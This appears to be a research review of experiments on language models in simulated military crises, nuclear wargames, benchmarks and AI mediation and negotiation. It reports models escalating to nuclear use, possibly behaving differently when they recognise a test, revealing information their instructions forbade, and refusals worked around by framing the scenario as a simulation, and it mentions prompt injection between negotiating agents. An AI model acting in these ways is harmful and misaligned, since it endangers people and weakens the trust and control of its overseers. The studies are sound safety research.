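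Re: Russia (2025), which discusses data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the gradual disarmament that followed the Cold War as effectively over. New technology can also make disarmament harder. According to *When Competition Becomes Contagious* (Seitz and Ji, 2025), improved missile defences and conventional weapons now let countries without nuclear weapons affect the nuclear balance, so an arms race between two states can threaten a third.

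States have had more success with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them and provides for inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syrian forces still carried out chemical attacks after Syria joined the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992. Both bans cover weapons that many armies considered unreliable or of limited use, which probably made them easier to give up. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that comprehensive limits on arming have been much rarer and were attempted only between the world wars and early in the Cold War.

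Japan's retreat from firearms lasted longer than any of these bans. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power in the early 1600s after a long period of civil war, restricted gun-making to licensed smiths and ordered few guns from them, and warriors went back to relying on swords (Noel Perrin, *Giving Up the Gun*, 1979).

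David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) suggests that the change was less complete. Firearms lost most of their military purpose, mainly because the country was at peace, but villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan's leaders then imported modern weapons and built a modern army, which defeated China in 1895.

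Japan could neglect firearms for about 250 years because one government controlled the country and no foreign power seriously threatened it. By contrast, if either the United States or China gave up military AI alone today, it would immediately face an armed rival.

### Civilian benefits from defence research

Military investment can also have good lasting effects. The Pentagon funded GPS and the network that grew into the internet. These famous successes don't show how much a typical research programme achieves, but broader studies also find benefits.

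In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across rich countries and firms within France. They used changes in defence research to isolate the effect of government funding, because those changes often follow international events rather than an industry's commercial prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research, and productivity grew faster.

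Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found longer-lasting effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They studied the US government's research contracts during the Second World War in fields such as radar and electronics. Places that received more of this work in a field still produced more patents in that field decades later. This is some of the most direct evidence that a burst of military research can shape where and what people invent long after a war ends.

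Neither study shows that military funding is the best way to get these benefits. Spending the same money on civilian research might have produced more of them, without the weapons. The extra benefit from military AI research is also likely to be smaller, because civilian companies already lead in AI and spend far more on it than the Pentagon does.

### Applying these cases to AI

These cases can show that reversal is possible, and they suggest it is easier when the weapons have limited military value, inspections are effective or there is no armed rival. Military AI currently meets none of these conditions, because armies find it useful, outsiders can hardly inspect it, and the leading powers are competing over it.

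The cases of nuclear weapons and Japanese firearms can't show how often early investment has lasting effects. Historians write about them because they are striking, while hundreds of weapons that armies bought and then scrapped get little attention. Nuclear weapons have also existed for only 81 years, so even the best modern example covers less time than the century or more that the 2022 claim is about. A Japanese observer in 1800 could reasonably, but wrongly, have believed that the country had given up modern firearms for good.

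Software also becomes obsolete faster than warheads. A targeting model from 2026 will probably be useless by 2040, so no treaty will be needed to remove it. The effects of today's spending are more likely to last through the habits and organisations that form around the software. For example, if armed forces stop requiring a person to approve each strike, their training, equipment and war plans may come to depend on that choice. Later governments could then find it hard to reverse, even after replacing all the software.

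## Experiments: AI models and people in simulated crises

Researchers have placed language models (AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT) in invented crises and recorded the models' choices. They did this because records of past wars can't show how a government would behave if it took advice from a language model or let one make decisions.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which eight copies of the same model governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, which the researchers scored by severity. The researchers ran the simulation with five models from 2023, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated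 even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also argues that if armed forces used such models, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because no method exists to verify that a model won't escalate catastrophically. This seems too strong, because inspectors can count warheads regardless of what software a government consults. A limit on how AI systems behave would be much harder to check, however.

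### Models against each other in nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

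In each turn, both models assessed their opponent and predicted its next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

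The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones are for destroying an enemy's cities and main forces.

| Level reached, share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
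| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450, the score for tactical nuclear use. This may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Threatening a strategic attack scores 850, so a model that went straight to that threat would apparently be counted too.

Full nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the two cases involving GPT-5.2, the model chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to full war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe full war as the model's own choice.

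Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. In games without a deadline, it lost every time to the other models, and its median peak escalation was 175, within the range of nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won 75% of the time. Payne suspects that safety training had made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this effect. He can't test this without access to OpenAI's training methods. The games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

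No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. However, the scoring rule rewarded continued escalation. In Fearon's bargaining model, both states gain by avoiding a war, whereas in Payne's game the more aggressive side gains territory and the other side loses the same amount. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces, but a model could still infer from earlier turns that it lost territory when it showed restraint.

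The rules don't explain everything, because models behaved very differently under them. In the same crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Asking models for advice

Other researchers ask a model to choose what a government should do from a fixed list of answers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios. CSIS and Scale AI collaborated on the work. According to Rivera and colleagues, Scale AI was also developing military decision systems for the US government.

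A quarter of the scenarios were about escalation. In some, the model chose between using force and not using it. In others, it could also recommend a threat, a show of force or a cyberattack as a middle option. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked aggressive when it had two options but mostly chose the middle one when it had three. A model can therefore seem aggressive partly because the researchers gave it no middle option.

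In scenarios about joining, keeping and enforcing agreements, all seven models recommended cooperation to each of the five main countries more than 75% of the time. These results don't support a general claim that language models favour conflict.

The same two institutions produced a larger test of nuclear decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, and asked every question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers.

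In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often recommended both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%), a combination that an average escalation score would hide.

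The models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% some answers involved nuclear weapons and others didn't. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could get very different advice, and testers who ask each question once could easily mistake a chance answer for a stable preference.

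The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. Many answers for China, for instance, mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

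On arms control, GLM-4.7 and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70% of their answers, but their only options were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. A conditional promise is often sensible between rivals, so the original format was probably a poor measure of how willing the models were to make a deal.

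### Wording and rewards

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game in which a nuclear attack always wins. Only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and the other can't retaliate. After nine fixed rounds of rising tension, an AI model advises the nuclear-armed country on its last move. The model's instructions don't mention civilians or morality, and they say that the country's leaders expect to win.

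Touchent tested nine models in four languages, using scenarios where the armed country was losing, level or already winning. The table shows how often four of the models launched an attack, as a share of 30 runs.

| Model | Losing, English | Level, English | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
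| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how some models behaved. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write its analysis in English, its launch rate in the winning case rose from 40% to 93%. When he kept the prompt in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. He suggests that Japanese words for nuclear weapons are more strongly associated with the weapons' victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data. Wording had less effect in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where extra sentences about threats to a country's survival and possible nuclear strikes raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points.

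GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes it possible to compare the same model under different rules.

| Experiment | What escalation brings | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, English | Certain victory without retaliation | Launched in every run |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, with a deadline | Territory before time runs out | Reached the tactical nuclear level in every game |
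| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Territory | Reached that level in 17% of games |
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | No score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These measures differ, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a benchmark question gives it one. Touchent also limited how much the model reasoned before answering. Still, GPT-5.2 escalated more when the rules rewarded escalation more, and the differences are so large that a single "nuclear use rate" for the model would be meaningless.

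The games still have some use, because a real government might tell a model to win, impose a deadline and fail to mention civilians. The experiments show that some models would then recommend extreme violence, but they don't show how often officials would give such instructions.

### Comparing models with experts

None of these results shows whether models are more dangerous advisers than people, because that requires putting both through the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

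The teams advised a US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second stage, they had to recommend a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) played separately under the same rules, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

Of the 21 possible actions across the two stages, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed some real differences.

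The remaining differences between the models and the experts were mixed. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, which could lead to escalation in another way. In the second stage, all three models more often chose to increase defence production, but there was no clear overall pattern. Payne says the experiment showed that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Lamparth and colleagues themselves say only that models "can be more aggressive".

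The models were poor at imitating disagreement. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A government that used such a model to rehearse a cabinet debate would probably miss objections a cautious minister might raise.

The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, perhaps because protecting people and ships came first.

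The models in this comparison are now old, and neither *AI Arms and Influence* nor *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* includes human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a crisis over Greenland, instead compares the behaviour of eight models with that of states in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Historical comparisons use real decisions, but the leaders in those disputes faced different facts from the models. Having teams of experts play the newer games would be a better test.

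### Losing a drone or a crew

Experiments with people can also show how uncrewed weapons change a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals respond to the shooting down of an aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had people on board in others. The rest of the scenario was nearly identical, so he could attribute differences in the response to whether the aircraft had a crew.

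Lin-Greenberg reported in the online magazine War on the Rocks that players escalated less after losing a drone. He also checked the results with a survey experiment. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article from his university (MIT SHASS), he explains that leaders are less likely to retaliate when they have lost "a machine but not a man or woman on board". In at least one real case like this, in June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a strike on Iran that he said would have been disproportionate.

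But Lin-Greenberg argues that drones also make leaders use force more often, because fewer of their own people are at risk. The two effects can cancel out. In a made-up example, a government flies 10 crewed missions a year near a rival's border, loses 5% of the aircraft, and responds to 20% of losses with an attack. It starts an average of 0.1 clashes a year. If it switches to drones, loses them at the same rate, and attacks after only 5% of losses, it can fly 40 missions a year for the same risk. Beyond that, drones make a clash more likely, even though each loss is less likely to lead to an attack. Comparing reactions to a shootdown doesn't measure how many more missions governments would fly.

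The finding is about replacing crews with machines, so it also applies to remotely piloted drones with no AI. It may not extend to an autonomous weapon that kills someone by mistake, because the victim's government would have lost people and might not believe that the attack was unintended.

Experiments give some support to Mishra and colleagues' view that autonomous weapons make threats more credible, though for a different reason than theirs. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over those systems. The same loss of control would make a false alarm more dangerous.

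### From simulated choices to real wars

In the games by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, a model's choice takes effect without anyone's approval. But Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared, in one way or another, that any nuclear launch decision will stay under human control. The benchmarks and Touchent's game more realistically treat the model as an adviser, but no person then decides whether to follow the advice.

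An adviser can still have a lot of influence. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials with too much information to process may come to approve a model's proposals with little thought. But they could also reject aggressive advice, or ask the model for objections to their own plans. Researchers could measure the model's influence by giving the same crisis to teams with and without its advice, much as Lin-Greenberg gave his teams different aircraft.

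Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Rivera and colleagues didn't tell their models that the crisis was simulated. Touchent told his models they were in an academic simulation, because several of them refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. This could bias the results in either direction. A model that treats the crisis as a game may launch weapons it would refuse to recommend using in a real one, while a model that recognises a safety test may act more cautiously than usual. Fictional countries and lists of lettered answers make either reaction more likely.

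The experiments give more evidence about how far a crisis might escalate than about how often crises would begin, because most of them start after a dispute has become dangerous. The version by Rivera and colleagues that began in peace is an exception, and it gives some evidence that older models could start a conflict by themselves. The percentages also aren't forecasts. A model that recommends nuclear use in 1% of expert-written nuclear scenarios won't necessarily do so in 1% of real crises, because most real crises never come close to nuclear war.

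None of these experiments estimated deaths, so the evidence on severity is indirect. Payne's scores only rank actions, so a score of 900 doesn't mean an action is twice as deadly as one that scores 450. Small samples are an even bigger problem, because a few extreme wars can account for most deaths. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude led a state 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and never reached full nuclear war. If those results were independent, a true rate of 19% would still produce no such wars 5% of the time, so a model that seems to have a firm limit could still be unacceptably dangerous.

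These researchers all tested general-purpose models that companies sell or release to the public. An army might train a model further on its own doctrine, connect it to classified documents or restrict what it can recommend, and any of these changes could make it more or less aggressive. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system in the form people will use. The experiments with language models also leave out much of military AI, including software that recognises targets in drone footage and steers weapons toward them. Such software could make wars deadlier even though it doesn't advise anyone on whether to start them.

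## Experiments: AI as negotiator, mediator and partner

While some researchers put language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers, others tested whether similar models could help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports one of the largest tests, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The team built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they debate rationally under ideal conditions.

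### Drafting statements that a divided group can accept

The participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model then drafted many statements for the whole group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the best drafts. The group voted on these and criticised the winner in private, and the system then revised it. People preferred the revised statement to the original winner about two-thirds of the time.

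To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as the human mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the system would do better than an experienced diplomat.

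The discussions also changed some people's views. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read each other's opinions.

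The benefit may come more from the method than from the AI, because group members' views converged similarly when the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's main advantage could then be that it writes a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

In a further trial, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit, probably the closest thing in the experiment to a conflict between hostile camps, didn't change. The researchers had also screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, and the system can't check whether what people write is true.

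Later work has mostly examined the idea's limits. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding up how strongly people like each statement would reward anyone who exaggerated. Using rankings reduces this problem, but participants can still misrepresent their opinions, as negotiators often do.

People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen what an AI mediator writes.

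*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's philosophical objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. The objection matters less in peace talks, where the goal is agreement. But a system that searches for widely acceptable wording could produce a text so vague that both sides sign it and then disagree about what it means.

### Mediating a dispute

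*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied a heated dispute. A buyer says a seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the buyer and 164 people played sellers, with GPT-5, an untrained person or nobody as mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
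|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that GPT-5 calmed the sellers is stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before GPT-5 intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators had no significant effect. However, another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with people's judgements of anger but hardly at all with those of fear and sadness.

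GPT-5 may also have been better at finding trades. When the two sides cared most about different things, such as the refund and the reviews, disputes mediated by GPT-5 tended to produce more joint value than those mediated by humans, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A plausible reason is that GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

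Other trials are smaller. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested software that prepares people for mediation, using a conflict between roommates. Its two studies had 38 and 22 participants, and neither followed them into an actual mediation.

None of these trials involved an armed or international dispute, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one that did. The nearest equivalent may be the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players, as European powers, make private, non-binding promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. But players win Diplomacy by taking territory, so a high score may reflect skill at forming alliances against others.

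### Who gains when AI negotiates

In some experiments, AI models do the bargaining themselves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, all running on GPT-4o-mini. These were paired with each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job offer.

Warm agents, which were instructed to be friendly and sympathetic, reached more deals. In the negotiations over the lease and the job, where the parties could trade one issue for another, they therefore created more joint value and earned more for themselves. But when a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents got less out of it and dominant agents got more. A government might accept worse terms to avoid a war. It would also be tempted to make its own agent a little more dominant than its rival's, and if both governments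 did this, they would reach fewer deals.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted to $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, whichever side they played. This gave the buyer the whole gain from the deal. Human negotiators settled at about $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the most the buyer would pay. Some models playing the seller also revealed their minimum early, although their instructions forbade it.

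These were small, cheap models, and more capable ones probably bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts where each side had private information. More capable models achieved more of the possible joint value and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

The review *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total value but bargained differently. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people held out for more and had more offers refused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which reports the experiment, adds that people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. A diplomat who delegated to a model might therefore get a deal that was worth as much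 as usual but that citizens at home considered unfair.

### Sharing a lake

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by defecting (putting its own interest first), but everyone is worse off if they all do. The choice between arming and holding back in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests AI models in such a dilemma.

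In one version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

If each copy catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so each gets 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. They all catch more by holding back, but any one of them can gain in the short run by catching an eleventh ton.

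GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, preserving the resource for a full year in 53% of runs. Many of the others exhausted it in the first month. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined an established group, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, so the drop was from eight successes to five. Communication reduced overuse by 21%.

Better design can improve such results. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in GovSim that couldn't communicate. Agents that tried to predict each other's choices had a total gain of 207. When each agent instead used the shared situation and its own assigned role to work out a division of labour, the total rose to 400. This method works best when the agents reason alike, because they tend to arrive at the same division. Rival governments would probably use different models and might not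 want their own to be predictable.

### Reasoning models that cooperate less

AI companies have increasingly sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these models cooperated less than ordinary models, though one might expect the extra reasoning to make the benefits of cooperation clearer.

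Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. Each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) to the player who gave it. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, although they all do better if everyone gives everything than if no one gives anything.

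| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The o1 and o3 models are the reasoning models here. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, so the results don't show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation. The models also differ in many ways besides how much they reason.

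*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) is a cleaner test because it changed only how a single model reasoned. GPT-4o cooperated much less often in a similar game when it was made to reason step by step.

Models can also fail to cooperate for reasons other than selfish calculation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told models to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where helping others had no downside. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

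### Rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. When the models played only once, they defected almost every time. Gemini did so with reasoning on or off, so avoiding reasoning models no longer seems to be a solution. Each model was told to maximise its own points, which usually made defection the rational choice.

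The researchers then changed the rules to make cooperation rational. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that six models achieved.

| Rule | How it works | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round but can see each other's record | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | The same partners will probably meet again | 59% |
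| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

In theory, any of these rules can sustain full cooperation, but the models often failed to cooperate. Under repetition, there was an 80% chance of another round each time, so partners played four more rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player that cheated a cooperative partner gained one point immediately. If the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the cheater lost one point in each later round, or four on average.

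Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others. Cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to 90–100%. This is encouraging for markets where customers can switch to a better model, but no similar process replaces uncooperative governments.

Contracts and mediation did best partly because the game carried them out, which nobody would do for two rival states. Repetition is the closest match to the situation of the United States and China, since they deal with each other repeatedly. However, a player that expects to win a decisive advantage has less reason to care about later rounds.

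Players can try to enforce cooperation themselves, but this can be wasteful. In the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, players could join a group whose members spent tokens to reward or punish each other. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. At medium reasoning effort, every copy of o3-mini joined. Their contributions should have raised the average payoff from 40 tokens to 46.6, but punishments used up most of the gain, and the average reached only 41.5.

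### Between the laboratory and rival states

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The most a seller could gain from settling the jersey dispute was a $3 bonus, and nobody was bound by the Habermas Machine's statements. People who have lost relatives in a war, or leaders who could lose power by making a concession, may respond very differently to the same proposal.

Hale and Gratch also gave both the human and the AI mediators each side's priorities, which governments usually hide. In a real crisis, a state might not tell a mediator how much it would concede, especially if a company in the rival's country ran the AI mediator. Hostile negotiators could also attack the software. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt injection, writing messages that trick another AI into following new instructions, could be an effective strategy.

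The simulated players also usually had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with groups of language models never gave one agent the right to seize everything left in a shared pool. Its simulation adds such an agent, which better represents a state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage.

Most of the tools help people find a deal or calm down enough to discuss one, but they don't help rivals trust each other to keep it. Only the tests of repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts directly address that trust, and the players in those tests were AI models.

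The measured effects would be too small even without these differences. If the failure rates in the jersey dispute are accurate, GPT-5 reduced the risk of failure from 54% with no mediator to 47%, a relative reduction of 13%. In the earlier offset example, cooperative AI had to reduce the risk of war by a third, even if every pair of rivals used it. A failed refund negotiation is very different from a war, so this comparison only roughly shows how far the evidence falls short.

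### What more funding could do

If the true failure rates were 54% and 47%, researchers would need about 800 disputes with GPT-5 as mediator and 800 without a mediator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying 1,600 sellers the trial's maximum of $6.50 each would cost only about $10,000. Researchers could also replace the AI buyer with a person, hide each side's priorities from the mediator and use professional mediators for comparison.

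Trials closer to international conflict would cost more, mainly because experts' time is expensive. Teams of experts could play rival governments in a simulated Taiwan crisis, like the one Lamparth and colleagues ran, with an AI mediator in half of the games. But that study's 48 teams would make only 24 pairs, probably too few to detect a moderate benefit. Researchers could also test AI mediation between groups with a history of violence, starting with local disputes over land or water.

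Some of this money could come from defence budgets. The US Air Force's research office helped fund Hale and Gratch's work, so anyone who counts spending by label could classify a study of mediation as military AI.

More funding can't make rival states keep their agreements, though. Researchers also couldn't easily run a randomised trial on real wars, because there are few of them and governments are unlikely to let chance decide whether they get an AI mediator.

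## Systems in use: AI in wars and in peacemaking

Armed forces have used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and peacemakers have tried it in Libya and Yemen. The battlefield record is much larger, but press reports often describe any drone or targeting computer as AI. These systems differ in whether a person or software picks the target and steers the weapon.

| | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Example |
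|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | A person | Most small drones in Ukraine |
| AI assistance | A person, sometimes from a list that software drew up | A person or software | Drones with AI guidance, the Maven Smart System |
| Autonomy | Software | Software | A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a description |

Only the last row meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack, so outsiders can't always tell whether an AI system assisted a person or acted autonomously.

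CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, found no full autonomy on the battlefield. By November 2026, activists were saying armed drones had independently picked and struck targets in a few places, but wide use had not begun, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

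### Drones in Ukraine

Small explosive drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) cites a Latvian intelligence estimate that drones account for 70–80% of the dead and injured on both sides. The French Institute of International Relations estimates that drones caused less than 10% of losses in 2022 and about 80% in 2025, according to The Public's *Drones have become the main force in the war in Ukraine*. Britain's defence secretary attributed 96% of Russia's casualties in March 2026 to drones while announcing a shipment of more than 120,000 drones to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia’s record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026).

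Both armies keep their casualty records secret, so several of these estimates may come from the same Ukrainian reports. That makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, but the share has clearly risen a lot.

These figures cover all drones, not just those that use AI. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and ordered 10,000 that year, while its factories built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Only about 0.5% of them had AI guidance, so it can explain very little of the growth in drone casualties through 2024.

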